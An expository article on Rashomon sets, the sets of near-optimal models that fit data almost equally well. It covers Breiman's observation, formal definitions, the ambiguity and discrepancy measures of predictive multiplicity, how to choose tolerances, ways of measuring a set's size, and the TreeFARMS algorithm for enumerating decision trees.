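# Rashomon sets: many near-optimal models and what they mean for prediction

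## What a Rashomon set is

A Rashomon set is the collection of models that predict some outcome almost as well as the best model does. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers work with such sets because, on many data sets, many quite different models have practically the same accuracy. Two models that are each right 80% of the time can be wrong about different people, so a loan applicant may be approved under one and rejected under the other. In that case, whoever chose which model to use also determined the applicant's result, perhaps without knowing it.

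### Models, loss and held-out data

A model here is a rule that takes what someone knows about a case and returns a prediction. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency funded an attempt to predict ozone levels in the Los Angeles Basin twelve hours ahead. The statistician Leo Breiman, a consultant on the project, describes it in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). The inputs were more than 450 weather measurements from the preceding days, and the output was the next day's ozone level. Any function from those inputs to that output would have counted as a model, but nobody searches through all functions. Breiman's team ran large linear regressions, which are weighted sums of the inputs, and then added some squares and products of the inputs.

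The family of models under consideration is the model class. All weighted sums of thirty given inputs form a model class, and so do all decision trees with at most eight leaves. (A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, and its leaves are the end points that hold the predictions.)

A model's loss measures how wrong its predictions are, so lower is better. For yes-or-no predictions, it is often the share of wrong answers, and for quantities such as ozone levels, it is often the average squared error.

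It matters which cases go into that score. The ozone team had seven years of records. They fitted their equations to the first five years, the training data, and kept the last two as held-out data, often called a test set. A flexible enough model can fit accidents of its training data that will never recur, so a low loss there may overstate how well it predicts new cases. The held-out cases are the fairer check. The project failed because the final equation raised too many false alarms.

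### Breiman's observation

Breiman told the ozone story as an aside in a polemic, which argued that statisticians had split into two cultures. Most statisticians, 98% by his guess, assumed that a particular kind of random process had produced the data and estimated its parameters. The rest treated the process as unknown and cared whether their predictions came true. Recht (2026), in *Predictive Models Are Never Clean*, recalls that this second attitude was still controversial in 2001 and reports that a graduate class on forecasting now takes it for granted.

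Breiman argued against the majority partly by pointing to what he called the Rashomon Effect, after the 1950 film by Akira Kurosawa. In the film, four people witness an incident in which one person dies and another is supposedly raped. In court they report the same facts but tell very different stories of what happened. Breiman saw the same thing in data analysis, where one class of functions often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that he credited a 1989 textbook by McCullagh and Nelder, which had urged statisticians to accept that data often support several models almost equally.

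Breiman's easiest example is an analyst who has 30 candidate predictors and wants the best linear regression that uses exactly five. There are 142,506 ways to pick five out of thirty (Breiman rounds to 140,000). Analysts usually keep the equation with the lowest residual sum of squares, which is the total of its squared errors. But many others will generally be within 1% of it, and the same happens if the analyst scores the equations on a test set instead. Breiman writes out three equations to illustrate such a near-tie. One uses predictors 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27; another uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22; the last uses 2, 7, 11, 13 and 28. The three equations share no predictors, so someone who wanted to know which variables matter would draw a different conclusion from each.

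Breiman saw the same effect in models other than regression. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data and grew a decision tree again, he could get a very different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network (a model made of many simple connected units) 100 times on simple data, starting with new random connection weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

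Breiman was criticizing the majority of statisticians. Two of them can fit different models to the same data, see both models pass the standard checks, and reach different conclusions about how nature works. But the same problem applies to his own approach. If predictive accuracy is the only test of a model, a forecaster has no grounds for choosing between equally accurate models.

### The formal definition

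Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the effect into an object one can calculate with, and called it a Rashomon set. In the form that most later work uses, it is

R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L∗ + ε }

Here F is the model class, L(f) is the loss of a model f, and L∗ is the lowest loss that any model in F attains. The tolerance ε (epsilon) is the extra loss a model may have and still count as near-optimal. If the best model in the class is wrong on 20% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong on at most 21%. Membership does not depend on how a model was found, or on whether anyone has found it. The choice of ε is a judgement, and it has large effects on everything that follows.

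The Rashomon set depends on the model class F. Suppose F contains only small decision trees, and we add neural networks with lower loss than any of the trees. The minimum loss L∗ then falls, and some trees that were near-optimal may no longer belong to the set, even though their own losses are the same.

Definitions differ on which model the tolerance is measured from. Fisher and colleagues used a reference model fixed in advance, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict how severe an injury is, because nobody knows which model in the class would be best on the whole population. If the reference comes from the class but is worse than the best model, the threshold is higher, so the resulting set contains the set around the best model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, start from the model with the lowest loss on the training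 data. This is now the common choice, and it is what "reference model" usually means.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) uses the same inequality but computes the loss on held-out data. A model can be in the set under one definition but not the other, so it is worth checking which one a paper uses.

Because nobody can list every near-optimal neural network, they train 100 networks at a time and keep those close to the best of the batch. They call the near-optimal models found this way the empirical Rashomon set, but Fisher and colleagues use the same phrase for the full set as computed from a sample of data. The terminology is generally inconsistent. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers and found the same object under names such as "set of good models" and "ε-level set".

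### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Model multiplicity means that several models perform about equally well but differ in some other way. Breiman cared mostly about differences in explanation. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) focuses on the people affected by predictions, such as defendants for whom a court wants a prediction of reoffending. It defines predictive multiplicity as near-optimal models giving different predictions for the same case, and measures it in two ways.

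Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one other model in the Rashomon set gives a different prediction from the reference model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change by replacing the reference model with a single other model in the set.

For example, three models each predict yes or no for the same ten cases, and each makes two mistakes. Model A is the reference.

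| Case | Model A (reference) | Model B | Model C | Who contradicts A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | wrong | B |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | B and C |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | B |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | B |
| 5 | right | right | wrong | C |
| 6–10 | right | right | right | nobody |

All three models have a loss of 20%, so loss alone can't distinguish them. At least one model contradicts A on five cases, so ambiguity is 5/10. Swapping A for B changes the predictions for cases 1 to 4, while swapping A for C changes only cases 2 and 5. (A and C are both wrong on case 1, so they give the same answer to its yes-or-no question.) The larger of these changes is four cases, so discrepancy is 4/10. Every case changed by a swap also counts toward ambiguity, so discrepancy can never exceed ambiguity, and it is often much smaller.

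For Marx and colleagues, ambiguity is the number of people whose prediction depends on the choice of model, and who should therefore have a say in that choice. Discrepancy concerns the consequences of actually replacing one model with another.

Accuracy limits discrepancy. On a yes-or-no question, two models conflict only where exactly one of them is wrong, so their conflicts cannot outnumber their combined errors. Any rival's error rate is at most the reference model's plus ε. Marx and colleagues therefore prove that discrepancy is at most twice the reference model's error rate, plus ε. Models A and B reach this limit, since each is wrong on 20% of cases and they conflict on 40%.

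Ambiguity has no such limit, because each additional model can differ from the reference on new points. Marx and colleagues show this with 100 points that have two yes-or-no features, 25 points for each combination. A point is positive when exactly one of its features is a yes, so no straight line separates the positives from the negatives. The four best linear classifiers each get 75 points right, so they tie even at a tolerance of zero, and each is wrong about a different combination. Any two disagree on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%. But for every point, at least one classifier disagrees with the reference, so ambiguity is 100%.

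Later papers do not always restate the measures correctly. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) describes ambiguity as the "average pointwise disagreement" between the reference model and the set. Taken literally, this means averaging B's four conflicts and C's two, which gives 3/10 instead of 5/10, though the paper's next sentence correctly refers to cases with at least some disagreement. Adding models to a Rashomon set can never lower its ambiguity, but adding models that agree with the reference lowers the average disagreement. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, writes of cases on which "two models" in the set conflict. This is correct only if the pair can differ from case to case.

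Some authors compare every pair of models, not just each model with the reference. This leaves ambiguity unchanged for yes-or-no answers, because if any two models differ, at least one of them differs from the reference. It can change ambiguity for numerical forecasts. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares all pairs and counts two forecasts as conflicting when they differ by more than a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 10, the reference forecast is 100, and two other forecasts are 94 and 106, neither conflicts with the reference but they conflict with each other.

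Multiplicity is different from uncertainty in the ordinary sense. Ganesh and colleagues relate uncertainty to a prediction's confidence and multiplicity to its consistency, meaning whether it would stay the same if the model changed. If every good model puts the chance of rain at 50%, the forecast is as uncertain as it could be, but the models agree perfectly.

### The same prediction for different reasons

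Two models can also make the same prediction in every case but use the predictors differently. Parikh's example is a regression with two predictors whose correlation is about 0.99. A model that relies on one of them, a model that relies on the other and a model that mixes them will all have nearly the same squared error, and their predictions will hardly differ as long as the two predictors keep moving together. If the predictors stop moving together, the models' forecasts will diverge, and no one could have foreseen this from the earlier data.

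Fisher and colleagues devised their Rashomon set to study this kind of difference. They scramble the values of one variable and divide a model's new loss by its original loss. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the variable, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling the variable doubles the loss. They report the lowest and highest ratios among the models in the set.

Apicella and colleagues use the term decision-basis multiplicity for models that make the same prediction based on different evidence. They find that it does not simply follow from the size of the Rashomon set or the number of conflicting predictions. The size of the set also does not reliably indicate how much its models' predictions conflict. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights often formed smaller empirical Rashomon sets than networks that differed only in the order of their training data, but their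 predictions conflicted more.

Someone who has found a Rashomon set still has to issue a forecast or make a decision, and there are four main proposals for how to do so. The first is to choose a single model by a further criterion, such as simplicity or fairness. The second is to combine the models by averaging their predictions or taking a vote. The third is to reconcile the models, using the cases where they conflict to find and correct errors until they largely agree. The fourth is to leave the disagreement in place and let it shape the decision, for example by passing contested cases to a person.

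## How close counts as equal: the tolerance threshold

To define the set of models that perform "almost as well as the best", researchers must choose how much worse a model may be, what to compare it with, and which cases and score to use. They make these choices differently, so the same value of ε can mean quite different things in two papers.

### Worse by how much, and than what

The inequality L(f) ≤ L∗ + ε uses an absolute tolerance, which adds a fixed amount to the best loss. A relative tolerance multiplies the best loss by a factor instead. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) admits a model if its expected loss is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest. Breiman's regressions "within 1%" of the lowest sum of squares were also near-ties by a relative tolerance.

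The choice between an absolute and a relative tolerance matters most when the best loss is very low. If the best classifier is wrong on 2% of cases, an absolute tolerance of one percentage point admits models that are wrong on 3%, which is 50% more errors. A relative tolerance of 1% admits only models that are wrong on at most 2.02%. For squared error, a relative tolerance also doesn't depend on units. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies every squared error by 10,000, so an absolute tolerance that admitted many models may now admit hardly any. But a relative tolerance is useless when the best model makes no errors, because any multiple of zero is zero.

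Some definitions drop the comparison with the best model. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) studies how predictions flip when a company updates its model, and it uses two versions of the set. One is the usual set around the model with the lowest training loss. The other, taken from Long and co-authors, admits every trained model whose loss is at most ε. If the loss is the error rate, ε = 0.01 then admits models with at most 1% error, rather than models within one percentage point of the best. A fixed ceiling makes sense when the requirement comes from outside, such as from a hospital that will not use a test with more than 5% errors. The set is empty if no model meets the ceiling.

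Fisher and colleagues took an approach between these, measuring the tolerance from a reference model fixed in advance. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) likewise requires only a satisfactory reference model, and treats the tolerance as dependent on the application.

The loss may include more than prediction error. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) adds a penalty for complexity before it compares models, so a decision tree with extra leaves must be more accurate to reach the same loss. *Falling Trees* (2026) compares its own sets of decision trees with those from TreeFARMS, a program that finds the whole Rashomon set of trees, and warns that direct comparison is difficult because the two methods minimise different objectives. An ε of 0.01 is therefore a different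 allowance under each objective.

### Which cases and which scores

Training loss is a particularly poor test of membership for large neural networks, because many of them can bring it almost to zero and would all count as near-optimal. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of conflicting explanations in scene understanding, distinguishes an ideal set, based on loss over the whole population, from a practical one, in which models are fitted on one sample and their loss is computed on another.

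A model that belongs in the population's set can miss the threshold on a held-out sample by chance. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) guards against this by raising the threshold by a margin εₙ. If C models belong in the population's set and the loss on any case lies between 0 and 1, the chance that at least one of them falls outside the widened set is at most C·exp(−2nεₙ²). With a million such models, keeping that chance to 5% or less requires a margin of 2.9 percentage points for 10,000 cases and 9.2 points for 1,000, which is more than most people would choose as the tolerance itself. The bound adds up the chance of a miss for each model separately, so it is too cautious when many of the models predict nearly the same thing. The wider threshold also lets in models that don't belong in the population's set.

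Ganesh and colleagues object to definitions that use loss alone, because developers choose models on other grounds too. Their definition starts from a list of measures, each of which compares two models and has its own threshold. Models h₁ and h₂ belong to the same Rashomon set if

δᵢ(h₁, h₂) ≤ εᵢ for every measure δᵢ on the list.

One measure might be the difference in accuracy and another the difference in how often each model wrongly rejects women. The two models can come from different model classes or from differently cleaned versions of the data, since developers choose those too. Adding a measure can only make the condition harder to meet.

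Taken literally, the definition does not produce one definite set of models. With a threshold of one percentage point, a model that is 80% accurate matches one that is 81% accurate, and that one matches a model at 82%, but the models at 80% and 82% do not match each other. Someone still has to choose a reference model and compare every other model with it. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) does specify one. In federated learning, organisations such as hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data, which also raises the question of whose cases should be used to decide which models belong in the set.

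Heilmann and colleagues give three ways to apply the tolerance across several participants: average the measures over all participants, require a given fraction of them to find the model acceptable, or let each participant have its own set. For example, with three equally large hospitals and a tolerance of one point, a model might match the reference model's accuracy at two hospitals and fall three points short at the third. Its average shortfall is exactly one point, so it belongs to the averaged set. It also qualifies if two thirds of the hospitals must find it acceptable, but not if all three must. If each hospital has its own set, the third would exclude the model because of the three-point shortfall, which the average hides.

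### What the tolerance lets in: least-squares regression

In least-squares regression we can work out exactly which models a given ε admits. Let X be the table of data, with n rows for the cases and p columns for the predictors. Let y be the list of n outcomes and β a list of p weights. The loss is the mean squared error,

L(β) = (1/n) ‖y − Xβ‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. Call the best weights b. The best model's errors, y − Xb, sum to zero when multiplied by any column of X, because otherwise a small change to that predictor's weight would reduce the loss. If we write y − Xβ as (y − Xb) − X(β − b) and square it, the cross term therefore vanishes, which leaves

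L(β) = L(b) + (β − b)′ S (β − b), with S = X′X/n.

A model is in the Rashomon set when the last term is at most ε. That condition describes an ellipsoid centred on b, which is a ball stretched by different amounts in different directions. The directions are the eigenvectors of S, and each has an eigenvalue λⱼ that gives how steeply the loss rises when the weights move that way. If cⱼ is the distance moved in direction j, the condition becomes

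λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λₚcₚ² ≤ ε.

Moving in one direction only, we can go as far as √(ε/λⱼ) before leaving the set. These distances are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid, and its volume is proportional to their product:

volume = Vₚ · ε^(p/2) / √(λ₁λ₂…λₚ)

where Vₚ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in p dimensions. The tolerance enters through the power p/2. With two predictors, doubling ε doubles the volume. With ten it multiplies the volume by 2⁵ = 32, and with forty by about a million. A statement that a problem has "many" good models therefore means little without the value of ε, whichever measure of size one uses.

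*In Pursuit of Simplicity* (Semenova, 2024) carries out an exact calculation of this kind for ridge regression, which adds a penalty of α times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The penalty adds α to every eigenvalue, so if the tolerance applies to the penalised loss, no half-length can exceed √(ε/α), however little the data constrain that direction.

Parikh's example of two predictors with a correlation of 0.99 gives a long, thin ellipsoid. If both predictors are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, S has 1 on its diagonal and 0.99 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01. With ε = 0.01, the half-lengths are √(0.01/1.99), or about 0.07, and √(0.01/0.01) = 1.0. Both weights rise together along the short axis, while along the long axis one rises and the other falls by the same amount.

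Suppose the best model gives each of two predictors a weight of 0.5. The Rashomon set then includes the models that put all the weight on either predictor alone. It also includes a model with weights of 1.21 and −0.21, so an analyst could report that the second predictor lowers the outcome. But in every model in the set, the two weights must sum to between about 0.9 and 1.1.

In least squares, the tolerance also directly limits how much predictions can differ, because (β − b)′S(β − b) is the average squared gap, over the training cases, between a model's predictions and those of the best model. With ε = 0.01, the root-mean-square gap is at most 0.1.

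But that is an average. No model in the set differs from the best model's prediction by more than 0.1 for someone one standard deviation above the mean on both predictors, but the gap can reach 1.41 for someone one standard deviation above on the first and one below on the second. While the correlation holds, the training data will contain practically nobody like the second person, so the difference barely affects the average loss.

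Other smooth losses behave in roughly the same way close to their minimum, with half the matrix of second derivatives in place of S.

### What a test set can tell apart

None of this determines what the tolerance ε should be. A user might set it to the most extra loss they can accept, or to the smallest difference in loss they can detect with the available data, in which case ε depends on the amount of data.

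Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers disagree on 10% of 1,000 test cases. They are both right or both wrong on the other 900, so only the 100 disagreements can make their error rates differ. Let d be +1 on a case where only the first classifier errs, −1 where only the second errs, and 0 otherwise. The average of d is the difference between their error rates. Because d² equals 1 on 10% of the cases, the variance of d is 0.10 minus the square of its mean, or about 0.10. The standard error of the difference is therefore about √(0.10/1,000) = 0.01, or one percentage point.

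The gap has to be about two points before chance becomes an implausible explanation by the usual 95% standard, so this test set is too small to support a tolerance of one point. With 100,000 cases and the same rate of disagreement, the standard error falls to a tenth of a point, and a one-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Paes, Cruz and colleagues (2023), in *On the Inevitability of the Rashomon Effect*, give a framework that ties the tolerance to this limit. In the form used in later work, the analyst takes the best model's error rate, the number of cases and a confidence level, and finds the smallest increase in error at which a statistical test would reject the hypothesis that two models are equally accurate. For any finite data set, that increase is greater than zero. If the model class contains several models within this margin, the analyst has no statistical reason to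 prefer one of them, and a better learning algorithm would not help. In this sense, some multiplicity is inevitable. This conclusion is about accuracy, though, and models that no test can rank may still make nearly identical predictions.

More data narrow the margin, but slowly. Parikh cites the standard result that, across a whole model class, the gap between a model's loss on the sample and its loss in the population is at most of the order of √(d/n). Here n is the number of cases and d is the VC dimension, which measures the class's flexibility. Halving this bound takes four times as many cases.

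Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, applied the framework to medical images. They trained 50 neural networks for each combination of five data sets and four network designs, and varied only the random starting weights of the last layer. They reject a fixed 1% tolerance as ad hoc. Instead they put a 95% confidence interval around the best network's error rate, and looked for the error rate at which another network's interval would no longer overlap with it. For the design called ConvNeXt, the test images give these results on four of the data sets:

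| Data set | Test images | Best network's error | Error at which the difference becomes detectable | Implied tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 156 | 10.9% | 23.7% | 12.8 points |
| OCT scans | 1,000 | 6.4% | 9.9% | 3.5 points |
| Blood cells | 3,421 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 0.7 points |
| Abdominal CT | 8,825 | 4.0% | 4.9% | 0.9 points |

The tolerance mostly shrinks as the number of images grows. The blood cell images depart slightly from this pattern because their error rates are close to zero, and such rates vary less from sample to sample. In the main experiment, 998 of the 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable from the best network in their group.

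A 12.8-point tolerance is hard to accept as a definition of "equally good". A network that misreads 23% of breast scans would be much worse for patients than one that misreads 11%, but 156 images are too few to show the difference reliably. Lockfisch and colleagues describe these models as equally valid, but the result supports only the weaker claim that we don't yet know whether some are better than others.

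They acknowledge that comparing intervals is conservative and can miss real differences. The method also doesn't account for all the networks being tested on the same images. McNemar's test does, by counting only the images that exactly one of two networks gets wrong, as in the calculation with d above. For ConvNeXt on abdominal CT, the interval method excludes 2 of 50 networks. Under McNemar's test on the same images, only 6 of the 49 alternatives (12.2%) are indistinguishable from the best network.

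That figure, by contrast, is probably too low. The best-scoring network out of 50 probably owes part of its score to luck, so its lead over the others looks larger than it is. When Lockfisch and colleagues used the network from their initial tuning run as the reference, 67.3% of the alternatives (33 of 49) were indistinguishable from it. A "statistical" tolerance still depends on the choice of test and reference model, and here those choices determined whether a handful of models or nearly all of them counted as equal.

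### The Model Confidence Set

Econometricians have a procedure designed for comparing many models at once. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, start from a list of candidates and remove the ones that are demonstrably worse. It works as follows:

1. Compute the loss of every candidate on every case, or in every period if the models are forecasting over time.
2. For each pair of candidates, divide the average difference in loss by its standard error, and note the largest result, ignoring signs. Resample the data many times to find out how large this maximum would typically be if all the candidates were equally good.
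3. If the observed maximum is not unusually large at the chosen significance level α, stop. The remaining candidates are the model confidence set.
4. Otherwise, remove the candidate with the worst standardised result against any rival, and go back to step 2.

For large samples, the final set contains all the truly best models with probability at least 1 − α, and each inferior model eventually drops out. The stopping rule keeps the repeated tests from adding up to a high chance of a mistake. As the data grow, the procedure becomes very unlikely to remove a best model while inferior ones remain. Once only equally good models are left, the next test wrongly rejects with probability of at most about α, and if it does not reject, the procedure ends.

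Hansen and colleagues also give each model a p-value, so that readers can apply their own α. In their example, the first six tests have p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.04. With α = 0.05, the procedure removes four models and stops at the fifth test. The sixth test, with a p-value of 0.04, would have removed another model, but the procedure never reaches it, so that model stays in. The model's reported p-value is 0.07, the largest from the first six tests.

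Hansen, Lunde and Nason tried the model confidence set on 25 regressions that describe how the US federal funds rate moved between 1979 and 2006. The method excluded every regression that left out the previous value of the rate, but it could rule out few others. One of the remaining models used only the previous value. In *Corrigendum to "The Model Confidence Set"* (Hansen, Nason and Lunde, 2014), they report that a programming error in another application, to inflation forecasts, had combined a test statistic with an elimination rule that did not suit it. They recommend the version based on the largest pairwise difference, described above.

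This procedure uses no ε. Weak data leave a large set, which Hansen and colleagues regard as a strength, and strong data can reduce the set to one model. The procedure compares only the candidates that someone has listed, so it gives no information about the rest of the model class. A Rashomon set with a fixed tolerance covers the whole class, but it does not shrink to the best model as evidence accumulates.

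### Fixed tolerances and large samples

Log loss shows how far a fixed tolerance can depart from the evidence. The log loss of a probability forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If L is a model's average log loss over n cases, then exp(−nL) is the probability that the model gave to the entire sequence of outcomes, which statisticians call its likelihood. For a model whose average loss is ε worse than the best, the ratio of its likelihood to the best model's is

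exp(−n(L∗ + ε)) / exp(−nL∗) = exp(−nε).

With ε = 0.01 and 100 cases, the ratio is exp(−1), or 0.37, so the worse model remains quite credible. With 10,000 cases, it is exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A fixed tolerance of 0.01 keeps the worse model at both sample sizes, even though the evidence against it is overwhelming at the larger one.

For comparison, the usual large-sample 95% confidence region for a model with ten parameters admits an extra average log loss of about 9.2/n. That is 0.092 for 100 cases and 0.00092 for 10,000. A fixed ε of 0.01 is too strict by this standard in the small sample and about eleven times too generous in the large one. (These figures assume that the cases are independent and that the model class is roughly right. Consecutive weeks of a time series are usually not independent, so they contain less information than their number suggests.)

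These points are compatible with using a fixed tolerance. A bank may know for certain that a simple scoring rule makes one more mistake per thousand applicants than a neural network does, and still prefer the rule because its staff can check it. With enough data, even a difference too small to matter in practice will be statistically significant. *Model Selection and Averaging* mentions choosing a tolerance by how much extra loss is acceptable in practice or by whether the models can be distinguished. It also constructs inner and outer confidence sets for the Rashomon set, so one can fix ε on practical grounds and still account for uncertainty about which models fall within it.

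The right tolerance depends on what someone wants to claim. A fixed tolerance is enough for proposing a simpler or fairer model that is slightly less accurate. To argue that a loan applicant was rejected because of an arbitrary choice between equally supported models, one must also show that the evidence could not distinguish the models' accuracy. If the model that would have approved the loan is demonstrably less accurate, the bank had at least one reason for its choice, though a tiny average advantage may not be a good enough reason to give that particular applicant. Whether the evidence can distinguish the models depends partly on how many cases were used to compare them, so a count of conflicting predictions within a 1% tolerance is hard to interpret without that number.

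### Tolerances in published work

Researchers mostly use small round numbers as tolerances. *Falling Trees* sets ε to 0.01 for its decision trees. Parikh cites a count of over 1,000 trees within 1% of the best on COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes ε as typically a 1–3% drop in accuracy. The argument is that a loss this small is acceptable, but a 1% tolerance chosen by convention is not the same as one that a hospital or a court has reached by working out how much harm an extra error does. For forecasts several steps ahead, a tolerance suited to next week may also not suit next month.

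*Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) instead chooses ε by how well the resulting models perform in active learning, where a program selects which unlabelled cases a person should label next. The program here selects cases on which a committee of near-optimal models disagrees. If ε is too small, the committee consists of near-copies of one model and the program keeps selecting cases that reflect that model's weaknesses, while too large an ε lets poor models influence the selection. In one example, average test accuracy rose until ε reached 0.016 and then declined. The paper recommends splitting the training data, fitting the models on one part and using the other to choose ε. This is a sound way to set up a committee, but the models in an accurate committee may not all be equally well supported.

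## How the size of the set is measured and its members found

The choice of tolerance defines the Rashomon set, but its size and members still have to be found. A class of linear regressions contains infinitely many models, and there are far too many decision trees, even small ones, to check one by one.

### Four measures of size

The simplest measure is the number of models in the set. It works for finite classes, such as trees of limited depth built only from yes-or-no questions. Regression weights can take any value, so the natural measure for regression models is a volume, like that of the ellipsoid in the previous section.

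Neither number shows whether near-optimal models are common or rare in the class. Semenova and colleagues therefore divide by the size of the whole class:

Rashomon ratio = volume of the Rashomon set / volume of the model class

In a finite class where every model has equal weight, the Rashomon ratio is the number of near-optimal models divided by the total number of models. It is also the probability that a model drawn at random from the class is near-optimal. Some researchers treat a large ratio as a sign of an easy learning problem, in which simple and accurate models are likely to exist.

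The pattern Rashomon ratio, which applies to yes-or-no predictions, counts distinct patterns of predictions instead of models. Each model's predictions for the n cases form a string of n answers, and models with the same string are counted once. The ratio is the number of different strings that the Rashomon set produces, divided by the number that the whole class produces. Suppose a class has eight trees that produce five patterns, and the four near-optimal trees produce two. The Rashomon set's size is 4, the Rashomon ratio is 4/8 and the pattern ratio is 2/5.

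### Problems with each measure

A count of the models in the set includes duplicates as separate models. One tree might split on whether a defendant is under 26 and then, on both branches, on whether the defendant has prior convictions. Another might make the same splits in the opposite order. Both trees sort people into the same four groups and make the same predictions.

Volume depends on how we parameterize the models. If we record a predictor in centimetres instead of metres, its weight becomes 100 times smaller, and the volume of the least-squares set falls by a factor of 100 even though the predictions stay the same. Semenova and colleagues give the example of a model that includes age in both years and days. Infinitely many combinations of the two weights produce identical predictions, so the volume is infinite without a penalty on the weights.

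They also point out that the volume of a least-squares set doesn't depend on the outcomes. The formula in the previous section contains only the tolerance and the eigenvalues of the predictors. If we shuffled the outcomes at random, the set would move to a new centre but keep its volume. With an absolute tolerance, the volume is the same whether the predictors explain the outcome almost perfectly or not at all.

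If we divide the volume of the Rashomon set by the volume of the whole model class, the ratio doesn't depend on the units, provided we use the same units for both volumes. But it can still change if we rewrite the parameters in other ways. Suppose a model has one weight w between 0 and 1, and the near-optimal models are those with w up to 0.25. The ratio is 25%. If we write w as u² and measure volume in terms of u, the same models are those with u up to 0.5, and the ratio is 50%.

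The ratio also depends on the size of the model class. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) cites a count of more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees of depth at most four with only ten yes-or-no predictors. According to *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025), a Rashomon set can exceed 10¹² trees with the same depth limit and number of predictors. A set of 10¹² trees would still be only about a billionth of the class.

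Semenova and colleagues estimated the ratio on 38 data sets for trees of depth seven, with a tolerance of five percentage points. They call ratios around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent large, and those of 10⁻⁴⁰ per cent or less small. These numbers are only useful for comparing data sets within the same class. The team also enlarged the class step by step on 52 data sets, allowing deeper trees or higher-degree polynomials. At first the best loss fell while the ratio rose or stayed about the same. Then the loss levelled off and the ratio fell. In that second phase, most of the earlier near-optimal models are still near-optimal, but the class has gained many more poor ones.

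Ratios this small are hard to estimate by drawing models at random. About 18,400 draws are enough to estimate any ratio to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, but none of them would land in a set that occupies 10⁻³⁷ per cent of the class. Semenova and colleagues instead drew 250,000 trees at a time, choosing the answer in each leaf to fit the training data so that good trees were more likely to be drawn. They then reweighted the draws to correct for this bias.

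The pattern ratio avoids the problems with duplicates and units, because it looks only at predictions. However, it counts two patterns that differ on one case in a thousand just as it counts two that differ on 400. It also merges models that agree on every listed case but would disagree about new people. And for very flexible classes it stops depending on the data. Once a class can produce every possible pattern, its best model makes no errors, and the near-optimal patterns are simply those with at most εn errors. The ratio is then

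[C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ, where k is εn rounded down

and C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose which i cases are wrong. With a tolerance of 20%, this is 56/1,024, or 5.5%, for ten cases. For 100 cases it is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, whatever the outcomes were.

### Finding every tree

For some model classes, a program can find every member of the Rashomon set. TreeFARMS, by Xin and colleagues, was the first to do this for sparse decision trees. It requires yes-or-no predictors and gives each tree the score

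objective = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the penalty for each leaf. The tolerance is relative. For example, if λ is 0.01, ε is 0.10 and the best tree has an objective of 0.20, the threshold is 0.22. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Find the best tree with an existing program called GOSDT, and compute the threshold.
2. Grow trees from the top. In a partly grown tree, some leaves are final and others may still split. Add the errors in the final leaves to the penalty for all current leaves, and assume for the moment that the unfinished leaves will make no errors. If the total exceeds the threshold, discard the partial tree and everything that could grow from it. With four leaves and final leaves that misclassify 19% of all cases, the total is 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23, so the tree goes.
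3. Add the errors that no tree can avoid. When people have identical predictors but different outcomes, any tree must be wrong about some of them. If the final leaves misclassify only 17% of cases, the partial tree passes the previous check with 0.21. It fails if unavoidable errors in the unfinished leaves add another 0.02.
4. Treat each branch as a smaller problem, defined by the cases that reach it. Many trees send the same cases down a branch, so the program can solve that problem once and reuse the answer. If the lowest possible objectives of the two branches add up to more than the threshold, discard the split.
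5. Store subtrees in groups. Subtrees that handle the same cases and have the same objective share one entry, and a larger tree is a reference to a left entry and a right entry. If each entry holds 1,000 subtrees, one pair of references represents a million trees.

A search for the single best tree can discard anything that cannot beat the best one found so far. TreeFARMS has to keep the looser threshold throughout, and it switches off two of GOSDT's shortcuts because they could remove near-optimal trees. Storing subtrees with the same objective as a group offsets much of the extra work. Many subtrees share an objective because the number of errors can take only about as many values as there are cases.

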